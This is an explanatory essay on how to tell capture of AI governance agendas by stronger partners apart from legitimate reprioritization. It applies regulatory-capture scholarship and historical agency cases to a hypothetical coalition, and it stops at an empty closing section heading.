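# Telling agenda capture apart from legitimate reprioritization in AI governance

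## What is the dispute over captured AI agendas about?

AI governance is the work of deciding how societies develop, use and restrain artificial intelligence. Governments do part of it through laws and public institutes, and companies, charities, universities and international meetings do much of the rest. None of these bodies can work on every problem that AI raises, so each has an agenda, which is a set of problems it works on in rough order of priority. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected risks of AI, describes choosing which challenges to take up, and in what order, as triage. Since 2023 several prominent bodies have changed their priorities. Observers disagree about whether these changes are capture by a stronger party or a sensible response to events.

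### One split, two histories

A hypothetical case shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. A small coalition has ten staff. Six work on the risk of an AI catastrophe, two on harms that AI already causes, and two on bringing AI's benefits to poorer countries. A much larger partner joins. A year later the coalition still has ten staff, but now two work on catastrophic risk and four on each of the other two areas.

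In one version of events, the change happens because the partner funds the coalition and drafts its plans. The partner covers two-thirds of the coalition's budget, one year at a time, and lends a policy officer to write the first draft of the annual work plan. The draft omits a planned study of how people might lose control of advanced AI systems. Nobody argues against the study. The director notices the omission but, with next year's grant in mind, leaves the draft unchanged. Over the following months, four of the six people who worked on catastrophic risk move to projects the partner prefers.

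In the other history, the partner gives the same money for five years with no conditions, and would stay whichever way the members voted. The members change their minds because of what the partner's researchers have learned from long work on faulty software that welfare agencies use to cut off payments. The researchers make a good case that hardly anyone works on this problem in the countries where the coalition has contacts, and the catastrophic-risk staff write a rebuttal. After hearing both sides over several meetings, the members conclude that better-funded groups now do most of what four of their own people were doing, and vote for the new split.

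Both histories end with the same staff in the same roles. The annual reports could match too, since either director might write that the coalition had broadened its work to reflect the full range of AI's effects. Outsiders often see only the coalition's work before and after the shift, which is not enough to tell which history took place. The size of the shift does not help much either, because good evidence can justify a change as large as forty percentage points, and a funder can buy a small one.

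Real changes are less clear-cut than this. A partner with money usually has arguments too, some of them good, and members may find an argument more convincing because a grant comes with it. They may not know how much the grant influenced them.

### The terms

Agenda capture, in the sense that fits the coalition's first history, happens when a stronger party, such as a government, company, funder or larger campaign, causes a lasting shift in what a body works on. The stronger party does this for its own ends, and the shift is not justified by the standard the body should answer to. Legitimate reprioritization is a change of priorities justified by new evidence, better reasons, or a change of values or mandate by someone with the authority to make it. A mandate is the task that a law, a founding document or an elected government gives to a body. These are working definitions. People who make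 the accusation of capture in public rarely define it.

Under this definition of capture, a coalition is not captured if a partner pushes it, for selfish reasons, toward priorities that were right anyway, even if the members dislike the pushing. A body can also drift toward worse priorities because its best people leave or a topic goes out of fashion. That is a mistake, but it is not capture, because no stronger party is behind it. A body that has not been captured can therefore still have unjustified priorities, and a critic who has found bad priorities still has to find their cause.

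Of the three areas of work, catastrophic risk concerns the risk that AI causes mass death, an irreversible loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, fraud, surveillance and job loss. Work on development and access aims to spread AI's benefits, computing power and decision rights to countries and people who lack them.

Catastrophic risk and present harms are both things to prevent, and people who disagree about them often disagree about how likely or how bad something is. Development and access is a benefit to spread. A coalition that moves two people from work on catastrophic risk to work on access is therefore weighing a danger against a benefit, and quite possibly one group's claims against another's, rather than only correcting an estimate of which danger is larger. Security, a word that appears in several of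 the real disputes, cuts across these categories. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could be catastrophic, AI-assisted fraud is a present harm, and an office with "security" in its name may work on either.

### Why agendas matter

People may dispute a change in how ten people spend their time even when no law changes and nobody loses a vote. The classic argument for taking such changes seriously is Bachrach and Baratz's *Two Faces of Power* (1962). At the time, sociologists studying who ran American towns kept finding a small elite, while political scientists kept finding that many groups shared power. Bachrach and Baratz traced the difference to assumptions and methods. The political scientists, notably Robert Dahl, studied who got proposals through and who blocked them in concrete decisions. According to a textbook from SLCC Pressbooks, this approach is attractive because researchers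 can observe outcomes, but they attend to the obvious and miss subtler forms of power.

Bachrach and Baratz argued that power has a second face. People also exercise it when they sustain values and rules of procedure that keep certain issues out of public debate, so those issues never come up for decision. When this succeeds completely, they wrote, an observer cannot connect it with any decision on a specific issue.

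Bachrach and Baratz's dispute with Dahl over New Haven, Connecticut, closely resembles the coalition's problem. The mayor, Richard Lee, worked with a citizens' commission, the CAC, which made no proposals of its own and vetoed none of his. Dahl concluded that the commission had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the commission, or the people it represented, might just as plausibly have had so much power that Lee proposed nothing they would fight. Dahl himself had noted how well Lee could estimate what the commission would support.

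The coalition's director, who thinks of the grant and lets the draft stand, is in Lee's position. A researcher who read the minutes would find no threat and no contested vote, even if the partner's money had decided what the draft left out. The partner may not have meant harm. Bachrach and Baratz allowed for a kind of dominance that the dominant do not notice because nobody has seriously challenged them. The policy officer who wrote the draft may have left out the study on loss of control because it did not come to mind.

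If silence can be a sign of power, a determined critic can find capture wherever people agree. Dahl saw this problem in 1958. He granted that an elite might have so much influence over ideas that "a kind of false consensus will exist", but held that nobody could confirm this without examining a series of actual decisions. Bachrach and Baratz thought he had largely missed their point. They were right that a lack of recorded disagreement doesn't rule out capture by the partner, but it doesn't prove capture either, so Dahl's demand for checkable evidence still stands.

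Dahl's remark about false consensus also raises a problem for the coalition's other history, in which argument persuaded the members. The University of Utah's *Relative Power*, a set of lecture notes, lists three faces of power, and the third is usually understood as shaping what people value. Suppose the partner had spent a decade funding the fellowships and conferences where the coalition's members learned which problems serious people work on. Their agreement would be sincere, and they would pass any test of whether they had heard both sides, but it would still be fair to ask where their sense of a good argument came from. This objection has limits, because everyone learns somewhere what makes a good argument, usually with someone else's funding.

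Specialists in AI policy regard agenda-setting as a main route of influence. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in the United States. Regulatory capture is the older scholarly concept, in which an industry repeatedly turns regulation from the public interest toward its own. The experts most often said that AI companies attempt it through agenda-setting, which came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, the capture of academic research in 10, and information management in 9. The media and cultural capture through status each came up in 7. In cultural capture through status, officials come to share the outlook of people they look up to, without any bribe or bargain.

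One outcome that worried these experts was regulation that puts too much weight on some policy goals at the expense of others. This resembles agenda capture, but regulatory capture is a narrower concept because it requires a regulator and, usually, a regulated industry. The invented coalition regulates nobody, and its partner might be a charity. The interviews are evidence of what a small group of 17 experts believe companies attempt, but they do not measure how often companies succeed.

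### Co-optation

A second idea from the social sciences, co-optation, explains how an organization can drift from its aims while trying to protect itself. The sociologist Philip Selznick used the term in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) to describe an organization absorbing outsiders into its leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to its stability or existence. He was studying the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress chartered in 1933 to build power and navigation works in a poor region of the American South. To win acceptance, the TVA ran its farm programme through established local institutions, which let powerful farming interests into its policymaking. According to Besharov and Khurana's *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* (2012), local and national support kept the agency alive long enough to develop its electrical power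 programme, but it also came to defend a relatively prosperous group of farmers and to oppose conservation policies that it was originally meant to promote.

Co-optation can change the party that extends the invitation or the party that accepts it. In everyday use, the strong co-opt the weak, as when a ministry offers a campaigner a seat on an advisory board and the campaigner goes quiet. In Tennessee, the aims of the inviting organization changed, and a coalition that admits a large partner to secure its budget runs the same risk. The everyday sense has a basis in Selznick too. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) interprets co-optation as a method by which leaders invite others to share power while trying to preserve the existing distribution of power. Both effects can occur in one partnership, so the word alone doesn't specify who changed whom.

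Whether the TVA's bargain was a bad one depends on what one values. Someone who cared mostly about electricity could think it was worth sacrificing conservation. Selznick's pattern seems to extend beyond one agency. *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, an analysis of five years of performance data from 500 organizations, supports the claim that partners in a network can bias an organization's actions toward its better-off clients. That bias affects who benefits from the work, however, and a coalition could develop it without changing its topics.

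The word also implies a moral judgment, which the people it is applied to resent. Guevara Fino (2025), in *The inner struggle*, describes a dispute among scholars of social movements, some of whom object that talk of co-optation judges activists' authenticity by categories remote from their own experience. The objection has some force here. A coalition member who changed her mind after months of argument would have good reason to be annoyed if an outsider told her the partner had co-opted her. But her annoyance is not evidence about the partner, since a member in the other history might be just as annoyed.

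### The charges, in both directions

Four disputes from 2023 to 2026 resemble the coalition's. Critics of the British government say it shifted the AI Safety Institute, which it founded in 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, toward national security and away from wider concerns. Critics of the US government say it shifted the US AI Safety Institute from safety toward the interests of American industry. The government renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and renamed it again in 2026. Critics of the international AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, say that host governments and companies pushed catastrophic risk aside in favour of investment, development and access. Critics of philanthropic funding say that a few wealthy donors used their money to give catastrophic risk an undeserved place in AI policy,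 which drew attention away from present harms.

The complaint about donors is that they pushed catastrophic risk onto the agenda, while the complaint about the summits is that a stronger party pushed it off. The two complaints can concern the same agenda at different dates. Someone who thinks donors and companies captured the early summits will see the later ones as a correction.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that concern about safety can also lead to capture by companies. Lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from AI know that they lack expertise, so they seek it mainly from the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. The argument applies equally to haste over fairness and privacy, so people who work on present harms cannot use it only against their rivals. *Brainrot* extends the idea of capture beyond industry to other special interests, and points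 out that think tanks, NGOs and academics all try to shape AI policy. Trying to shape policy cannot be enough for capture, because everyone who takes part in politics does it.

The coalition could also have shifted in the opposite direction. In this version, it starts with two people on catastrophic risk and four on each of the other areas. A donor who fears an AI catastrophe joins, and twelve months later 60% of the coalition's people work on catastrophic risk and 20% on each of the other areas. The donor's money may have caused the change, or the members may have read the donor's evidence and found it convincing. Anyone who uses the numbers to classify the shift away from catastrophic risk as capture has to classify this shift as capture too.

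## What must be shown to prove capture?

A critic cannot tell from headcounts whether the larger partner captured the coalition, so they need other evidence. Scholars of industry regulation have argued since the 1950s about what that evidence should be, and have long experience distinguishing capture from things that look like it.

### From a lawyer's letter to a strict definition

In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, which had created the federal commission that supervised railroads. Olney thought the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost in name only. He predicted that it would lean further toward "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged. The letter became a core piece of evidence for the political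 scientists Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein, who developed the theory of capture in the 1950s.

In 1971, the economist George Stigler made a stronger version of the theory, arguing that industries acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit, for example by using licences to keep out competitors. In the classic account, as Engstrom (2013) summarizes it, a rule may bring large gains to a few firms and cost each member of the public very little, so the firms have more reason to organize. Stigler also proposed a way to find out whom a law was for. Because announced goals can be misleading, he wrote, "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects".

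In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) reject inferring capture from who benefits. They cite the economist Roger Noll's point that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. They also think scholars made too much of Olney's letter, which records what one interested observer expected the commission to do and contains no evidence that the commission did it.

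On Carpenter and Moss's definition, an industry captures regulation when it deliberately acts to turn the rules, or the way officials apply them, from the public's interest to its own, and does so "consistently or repeatedly". They use the word "industry" as a shorthand. A labour union or a group of activists might value safety or the environment more than the public does, and could capture a regulator too. From the definition they derive three things that a person alleging capture ought to supply:

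- a "defeasible" model of the public interest, meaning one that other people could show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from the public interest and toward the industry or other special interest;
- action and intent by that interest in pursuit of the shift, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

### Why each part is needed

A critic who gives no account of the public interest can call any unwelcome decision capture. If a medicines regulator starts approving drugs faster, drug companies gain, and so do patients who need the drugs, but other patients may suffer side effects that a longer review would have caught. Whether the regulator moved away from the public interest depends on how one weighs these effects, and a critic who never says how cannot be proved wrong. Carpenter and Moss ask only that the critic offer an account and defend it, and they don't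 choose one themselves. They mention the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics as candidates. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested another, the intent of statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. Which account suits an AI agenda is a separate and large question.

Evidence of who benefits does not by itself establish the required shift. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, reviewed several generations of research that found agencies' decisions correlated with the wishes of industry, but few of the studies could show that the correlation was capture. An agency might be representing a legitimate constituency or giving some firms more weight for good reasons, and on some questions the public and the industry want the same thing. The political scientist Nolan McCarty adds that regulators of a complex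 industry need information that only the firms have, so their decisions may look friendly to industry even when they are doing the best they can for the public. Bagley (2010), in the US Senate testimony *Protecting the Public Interest*, said that in practice capture can look a lot like cooperation.

Even a real shift in the industry's favour may be a mistake, a coincidence or the result of an agency drifting, so Carpenter and Moss also require action and intent. They don't accept motive alone, and quote a P. D. James character who remarked that every death would be suspicious if one looked only at motive. Critics most often leave out the evidence of action and intent, presumably because firms' efforts to influence regulators are hard to document.

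The standard is very demanding. Carpenter and Moss suggest that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once controlled entry to the American airline business, probably comes closest to meeting it. Critics of the board made all three claims, but Carpenter and Moss find that even there proof of the industry's action and intent "remains elusive". If they cannot find a case that clearly meets the standard, it will surely miss some real capture. They accept this because they think people currently diagnose capture too often. A charge can therefore fail the test and still be true, so "unproved" is a fairer verdict on most failed charges than "refuted".

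Proving capture also leaves open how much damage it did. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong if it is not. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the same book, express this with a simple inequality. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, *C* the loss due to capture, and *η* the net benefit that a policy must reach to be worth having. Capture is strong when

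*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*.

A regulation with benefits of 100, costs of 60 and an *η* of zero is still worth keeping if capture causes a loss of 10, but not if the loss is 50. Stigler and many of his followers moved quickly from alleging capture to recommending deregulation. Under weak capture, as in the first case, deregulation would eliminate a net benefit of 30.

### Looser tests

Some scholars think this standard misses the most common kind of influence. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) begins with a 1992 lawsuit in which Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the bank's main federal regulator proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. Under that rule, only the law of South Dakota, where the bank had put its credit card business, would apply to them. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and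 Citibank won. Kwak describes a long series of similar decisions by financial regulators in the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009.

Kwak concedes that the strict definition of capture is hard to satisfy, even though this looks like capture to an outsider. Freeing banks from fifty different sets of fee rules might have made credit cheaper, and there were plausible arguments for deregulation in general at the time. The regulator in Smiley's case might even have reached its view by reading the statute. Kwak therefore asks instead why regulators so often found the industry's arguments more convincing.

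Kwak's answer is cultural capture, which works through identity, status and relationships. Officials trust people they see as members of their own group, adopt the views of people they look up to, and avoid upsetting people they will meet again. In one experiment Kwak cites, people sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group. In another, people bargaining over money made better offers to those labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were effectively random. Finance had advantages in all three areas. Between 2009 and mid-2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists. The head of one agency estimated in early 2011 that large institutions or corporations accounted for more than 90% of its 475 meetings over five months.

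An industry can cultivate such ties on purpose, but they also form without a plan when officials and bankers went to the same law school or have children in the same class. Cultural capture can therefore happen without the intent that Carpenter and Moss require. It can also happen where the industry's position is a reasonable reading of the public interest. Kwak says it is "not necessarily capture as strictly defined", and he thinks that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome. In a short blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, Kwak (2013) admits that the hard part of the work was telling cultural capture apart from "plain old ideology".

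Carpenter and Moss make no exception for cultural capture. They count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if it harms the public and firms deliberately brought it about for private gain. Their position seems right for a public accusation, though ignoring Kwak would be a mistake. The experiments make it likely that status and friendship sway officials to some extent, but they don't show that either decided any particular banking rule. Cultural capture is most useful for explaining how a stronger party could cause a shift. A critic still has to show that a shift away from a defensible baseline occurred and that the stronger party set out to produce it.

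Yackee (2014), in *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking*, sets a different test. She defines capture as control of an agency's decisions by an outside group of people or organizations, and considers influence necessary for capture but not sufficient. She applied this definition to a sample of US Department of Transportation rules. American agencies usually publish a draft rule, invite comments and then issue a final version, so a researcher can see who commented and what changed.

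In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, Wallach reconstructs how Yackee infers control from influence. She looks for sustained and disproportionate business involvement in rulemaking, and for consistent business influence over the results in a direction that seems to run against what other political actors wanted. Wallach objects that she never says what public interest the department was supposed to have departed from. He adds that her data would look the same whether business had captured the department or had won its arguments legitimately.

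The objection is serious. Suppose truck manufacturers comment on ten draft rules about brakes and get the change they want in eight. Officials may have deferred to them out of habit, or the manufacturers' engineers may have known more about brakes than anyone else who wrote in. A researcher who counts comments and changes would get eight out of ten in both cases. The condition about other political actors helps a little, because it makes it less likely that the department was just following elected officials. But elected officials can be wrong about brakes, so the manufacturers could meet that condition and still have won on the merits.

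The same gap appears in a rougher test that the law professor Sidney Shapiro offered at a panel discussion. The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* reports his argument that when an agency frequently adopts rules favouring the firms it regulates, this "raises at least an inference of capture". Such a pattern is a sensible reason to investigate, but some well-known cases show that it would be a poor basis for concluding that capture occurred.

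### Three charges that weakened on inspection

The Minerals Management Service looked captured by almost any test. This US agency regulated offshore oil and gas drilling and also collected the government's revenue from it. In April 2010, a fire on the Deepwater Horizon rig led to a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The agency's record included bribery, excessive gifts, and drug use and sexual misconduct involving its employees and people from the industry. Time's *The Minerals Management Service* quoted a district manager's explanation for why staff accepted gifts from oil companies, "they skeet shoot together", and said there was "no doubt" that the agency had been captured.

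Carrigan (2014), in *Captured by Disaster?*, noted that most observers asked why the industry had captured the agency and what to do about it, but paid less attention to how far capture had gone or how much of the spill it explained. The critics' main evidence about policy, as opposed to personal conduct, was that the agency put energy production first. Carrigan reviewed the agency's history and found broad public support for that priority, as well as pressure from voters and from legislators who had given it potentially incompatible aims. Wallach comments that the agency was embracing its mandate, not perverting it, when it hurried to open 5.8 million acres of the Gulf that had been off limits.

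Carrigan's evidence does not dispute the bribery, but it weakens the inference from bribery to policy, because elected politicians and the public had pushed the agency in the same direction as the oil companies. How far this clears the agency depends on how the public interest is defined. Someone who defines it as what voters and Congress chose will mostly acquit the agency, while someone who defines it as the lowest expected cost to society, including spills, may still think the priority was wrong but will have to spread the blame more widely. Support for drilling also had limits. *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan's later chapter on the spill, describes a political climate divided between two competing narratives, one of them summed up by the chant "drill, baby, drill".

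The diagnosis also affected the remedy. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), the government decided to break up the agency one month after the spill, apparently believing that separating its functions would have made the accident less likely. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) disputes that combining such functions made this agency and others like it fail.

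New American coal mine safety laws tend to follow accidents that make the news. Critics of the Mine Safety and Health Administration see a cycle of capture in which the industry dominates its regulator, the regulator neglects prevention, miners die, and a brief period of strictness follows before the industry regains control. Gordon and Hafer (2014), in *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture*, point out that inspectors also answer to political superiors, who may go easy on firms because the voters chose a government friendly to business. If so, enforcement should change when the leadership changes, even if the industry's influence stays the same. Gordon and Hafer found that it did, with political appointees having a measurable effect on what the regulator did beyond the influence of industry. Public attention to mine safety also mattered.

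This evidence weakens the claim that the mining companies dictated enforcement. It is less useful against a critic who suspects that the companies captured the politicians, which Carpenter and Moss's definition would also count as capture because it covers legislatures as well as agencies. But that would be a new accusation against different people, and the critic would need new evidence of what the companies did to win the politicians over.

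The oldest of the three charges fared worst. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, which allocated American radio frequencies, decided not to widen the band available for broadcasting. In the standard account, established broadcasters captured the commission to keep out competitors. The economist Thomas Hazlett, a leading proponent of this account, relied heavily on a single source, *Radio Broadcast*. David Moss and Jonathan Decker checked the record to see who else had taken a position. *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics* (Moss and Lackow, 2008; Lackow later published as Decker), an early version of their work, reports that every major interest group publicly opposed a wider band.

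Radio engineers opposed expanding the broadcast band because they feared interference from the new channels. Manufacturers feared that existing sets would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose more of the usable frequencies to commercial stations. The broadcasters were divided at the commission's hearings, and some of them were the strongest supporters of expansion. Moss and Carpenter conclude that the evidence for capture in this episode is "essentially zero". There is no sign that broadcasters tried to exert improper influence, and they would hardly have needed to, because nearly everyone else wanted the same result. The older account had been convincing because broadcasters had a motive and got their way. Moss and Lackow conclude that a historian testing a theory must search for evidence against it as vigorously as for evidence in its favour.

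### Applying the test to AI agendas

A critic of an AI institute, summit or coalition can use much the same test. The critic would have to state what the body's priorities should have been, in terms others could dispute, and show that its work moved lastingly away from them and toward what a stronger partner wanted. They would also have to show that the partner acted to bring this about, and that its money, authority or access plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change. This last point needs care because of the problem with Yackee's data. If the partner only offered good reasons, and the body would have accepted them from someone with nothing to give, the partner caused the change but did not capture the body.

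Intent is harder to carry over to AI governance. Carpenter and Moss require an industry to push regulation away from the public interest "actively and knowingly". That makes sense for a company seeking profit, but donors and campaigners usually believe that their priorities are the public interest. A donor who funds work on catastrophic risk because they fear a catastrophe is not knowingly acting against the public interest, and neither is a government that wants an institute to spend more time on fraud. Under a strict reading, no sincere partner could be found to have captured a body. For AI agendas it seems better to ask whether the partner set out to steer the body toward work the partner wanted, whether or not it believed that work served the public.

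This change makes intent a weaker test. Intent is hard to prove in the regulatory cases because a firm has every reason to hide an attempt to bend the rules. A donor often publishes its priorities and the grants it makes to advance them, so intent in the looser sense is easy to establish, and nearly all philanthropy would meet that standard. More of the case then has to rest on the baseline and on causation, which are the parts people are most likely to dispute.

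When the stronger partner is a government, its authority also matters. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation through channels that voters have sanctioned is less likely to count as capture than deregulation that a regulator starts on its own initiative. By the same reasoning, a minister who openly gives a public institute new priorities may be choosing badly, but setting those priorities is normally part of the job. A critic who calls this capture would need to show that the minister exceeded that authority, or that a company or another government had captured the minister. As with the mine inspectors, the claim that the higher authority was captured needs its own evidence. A government that pressures an independent charity can't use this defence, because it has no authority to set the charity's priorities.

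Attention is also harder to trace than a rule. A regulation has a text and a date, and often a file of public comments. When the regulator in Smiley's case proposed two further rules in 2003, it received more than 2,700 letters. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the rules, and researchers could later compare the letters with the final version. A coalition of ten people does not publish a draft agenda and invite comments. Its priorities are spread across budgets, job advertisements and the topics that staff stop raising in meetings, and some of the most important changes are studies that nobody began. The radio case shows that a regulator can be accused of capture for refusing to act, but Moss and Decker could study that refusal because the commission had held hearings about it.

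An institute also makes fewer decisions to examine than a transport department does. Carpenter and Moss describe capture as regulation "consistently or repeatedly" turned from the public interest. A transport department produces enough rules for a researcher to look for such a pattern, whereas an institute may change direction once in three years. A critic can partly make up for this by tracing that change from the partner's first request to the final budget, but one change is still weak evidence of a repeated pattern.

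In the coalition's first history, if the director said that she let the draft stand because of next year's grant, a critic would have good evidence that the money affected the plan. The partner's intent would be less certain, since the omission may have been an oversight. An email in which the partner asked the officer to move the coalition toward the partner's own projects would show intent. Even then, a defender could reply that the study was a poor use of two researchers' time and that the coalition was better off without it. To answer that, the critic would have to say what the coalition ought to have been working on.

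## By what standard is an AI agenda set rightly?

To say what the coalition should have worked on, we need to know what policy would look like without capture, which Engstrom describes as a difficult counterfactual question. It is harder still because people can present virtually any policy as good for the public. Wallach thinks that the word "capture" often lets critics skip the question. Once they have called an agency captured, they can dismiss its policy's defenders as tools of special interests without explaining what is wrong with the policy.

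People judge AI agendas by at least five standards, often without saying which. They may expect a body to keep to its mandate, do the most good it can, follow an elected government, decide by a fair procedure, or give priority to people who bear the harms and had no say. These standards can lead to different verdicts on the same change in priorities, so a critic who never names one can switch standards whenever the argument goes badly.

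### Keeping to the mandate

This standard builds on Carpenter's suggestion in ProMarket that critics measure capture against the intent of statutes. It is attractive because legislators wrote the text before the dispute began, so critics don't need their own theory of the public good. Courts already check whether agencies follow legislative intent. Carpenter also separates capture from waste, since a regulation whose costs exceed its benefits may be unwise without being captured. He admits that nobody has done enough systematic work on how often agencies depart from a statute because of industry pressure and how often they do so for other reasons.

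But an industry can capture the statute itself. Carpenter and Moss note that Stigler's classic examples of capture, truck weight limits and occupational licences, were mostly the work of state legislatures. They add that once a statute favours an industry, it is very hard to make the agency that applies it serve the public again. Engstrom doubts that the congressional subcommittees that write bills are less open to influence than agencies. In 2012, both of Iowa's senators and two of its five representatives sat on agriculture committees. Political scientists disagree, however, about whether committee members differ much from their colleagues.

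A statute can also leave a lot of room for argument about what it requires. In the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate tobacco under its existing law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, presents this as an agency overcoming capture. Wallach points out that every former chief counsel of the FDA opposed the move. The law seemed to require the agency to take tobacco off the market entirely, because nobody could show that it was safe as a drug. Someone could therefore think the FDA was exceeding its mandate without caring how tobacco companies fared.

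Defenders of the statutory baseline can accept these points and treat capture of the legislature as a separate charge. A statute is at least public, and voters can get it changed.

The defence is much weaker when a body's only mandate is a press release or a ministerial speech. A minister can't rewrite a statute alone, but can replace one speech with another. The new speech then becomes the mandate, and an institute that obeys it is faithful by definition. A critic could still use the standard against staff who ignored the minister, or against a company that persuaded them to, but not to judge whether the minister had good reasons. Press releases are also vague. A promise to "make AI safe" covers work on loss of control, on fraud and on faulty welfare software, in any proportion.

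Critics do better to treat such a document as a public promise. The government may withdraw it, but people who relied on it, such as staff who took jobs at the institute, can reasonably expect an explanation. Critics need one of the other standards to judge whether that explanation is good enough.

### Doing the most good

Under the expected-value standard, a body should put its next dollar where it can expect to do the most good. The expected value of a project is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Nobody can complete that sum for a whole AI agenda. People who use the standard, many of them in the effective altruism movement, usually break the problem into three factors:

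good per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness.

Scale is the good that comes from solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that would be solved by increasing the resources for it by 1%. Neglectedness is the percentage by which an extra dollar increases those resources. A researcher who joins a field of 10 people enlarges it by 10%, while one who joins a field of 1,000 enlarges it by 0.1%. A smaller problem that few people study can therefore rank above a larger one that many study.

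The standard usually gives catastrophic risk a great deal of weight because the scale is so large. If a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, a project that lowers its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, more than a project on present harms that is certain to save 500. But if the first project lowers the probability by only one in 100 million, it saves 80 lives in expectation, fewer than the second. The ranking changes at about one in 16 million, and no experiment could show a coalition whether its study of loss of control lowers the probability by more or less than that.

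This is the objection from deep uncertainty, where people have no agreed way to assign probabilities. A related objection concerns small probabilities in general. If the stakes are high enough, even a minute chance of preventing a disaster outranks any certain benefit, so whoever describes the largest disaster gets the budget. Donors who fear a catastrophe could justify nearly any grant this way.

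Defenders reply that people who worry about an AI catastrophe mostly put its probability at several per cent or more, which is no more far-fetched than risks that governments and insurers plan for. They add that a body can't avoid relying on some estimate, since a coalition that assigns nobody to catastrophic risk is acting as if the work were worth nothing. Both points are fair, but they concern the probability of a catastrophe, while the calculation depends on how much one project would change that probability. A sensible way to use the standard is to check whether a ranking holds across a wide range of estimates, and to distrust the ranking if it depends on a single estimate.

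Comparisons within a single field are easier. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) selects 18 areas of work for their importance and cost-effectiveness, and describes the result as a "living" draft. Choosing among security projects doesn't require deciding what security is worth compared with access to AI in poorer countries.

Some philosophers object to adding up benefits across people even when the numbers are known. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, applies an argument from John Rawls to health budgets. One person may reasonably accept a loss now for a larger gain later, but a health service that imposes losses on some patients for larger total gains to others treats society as if it were one person. In the AI case, lowering everyone's risk of death by one in a million is a tiny benefit to each person, while a family that wrongly loses its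 welfare payments suffers a large loss. Someone who favours work on catastrophic risk could answer that if the catastrophe comes, each victim loses everything. Ethicists disagree about whether to compare people's chances beforehand or their losses afterwards, and an AI institute will not settle the question.

### Following an elected government

Carpenter and Moss mention the repeated choices of democratic majorities as a possible measure of the public interest. They cite James Madison, who warned in 1787 that even a majority could be a faction if a shared passion or interest set it against the lasting interests of the community. A policy that several governments have kept therefore has stronger authority than one backed by a single election.

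The best argument for this standard is that being right about a problem does not give anyone the authority to decide for other people. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) criticizes standard accounts of AI governance for treating safety audits, benchmarks and risk scores as clear signs that a system is acceptable. Abiri argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. The same could happen to an institute whose experts chose excellent priorities that the public had never endorsed.

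On this view, an elected government may change how much weight an agenda gives each issue. If it campaigned on protecting pensioners from fraud, it can tell a public institute to give fraud more weight. But it can't change the facts. A minister's announcement that the danger has passed doesn't make an AI system less useful to someone building a weapon. A government that cites new evidence when only its preferences have changed is misleading the public.

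Voters rarely choose a government because of its AI policy, so it may have only a weak mandate for any particular change to that policy. The people most affected may be abroad or not yet born. Companies can also capture ministers, just as they can capture legislators. Defenders of the standard can accept all of this and reply that voters can remove a government but not a donor or a panel of experts. The political pressure on mine inspectors looked different from capture for much the same reason.

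The quality of authorization varies too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) contains a rubric that grades the legitimacy of AI governance in four steps:

- "strong" requires authorization through a deliberative legislative process, with public reasons that people of different outlooks could accept;
- "adequate" allows minor gaps in those reasons;
- "strained" covers significant gaps, such as secret criteria or delegation to people whom nobody elected;
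- "failing" applies when private actors exercise something like governmental authority without answering to the people affected.

A parliament that debates an institute's priorities and votes to change them could earn the top grade. A minister who changes them in a speech without giving reasons would probably be graded "strained". The rubric hardly applies to the coalition because it has no governmental authority.

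Experts seem ambivalent about public involvement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports on a policy Delphi, a method of questioning experts in several rounds, about the future of European AI governance. Several respondents called citizen participation important in their written answers, but the group rated it lowest on a list of priorities. One respondent said that Europe first needs governance mechanisms that participation could feed into. The paper suggests that the experts may have doubted that participation was feasible, so the rating is not good evidence that they think the public should be excluded.

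### Deciding by a fair procedure

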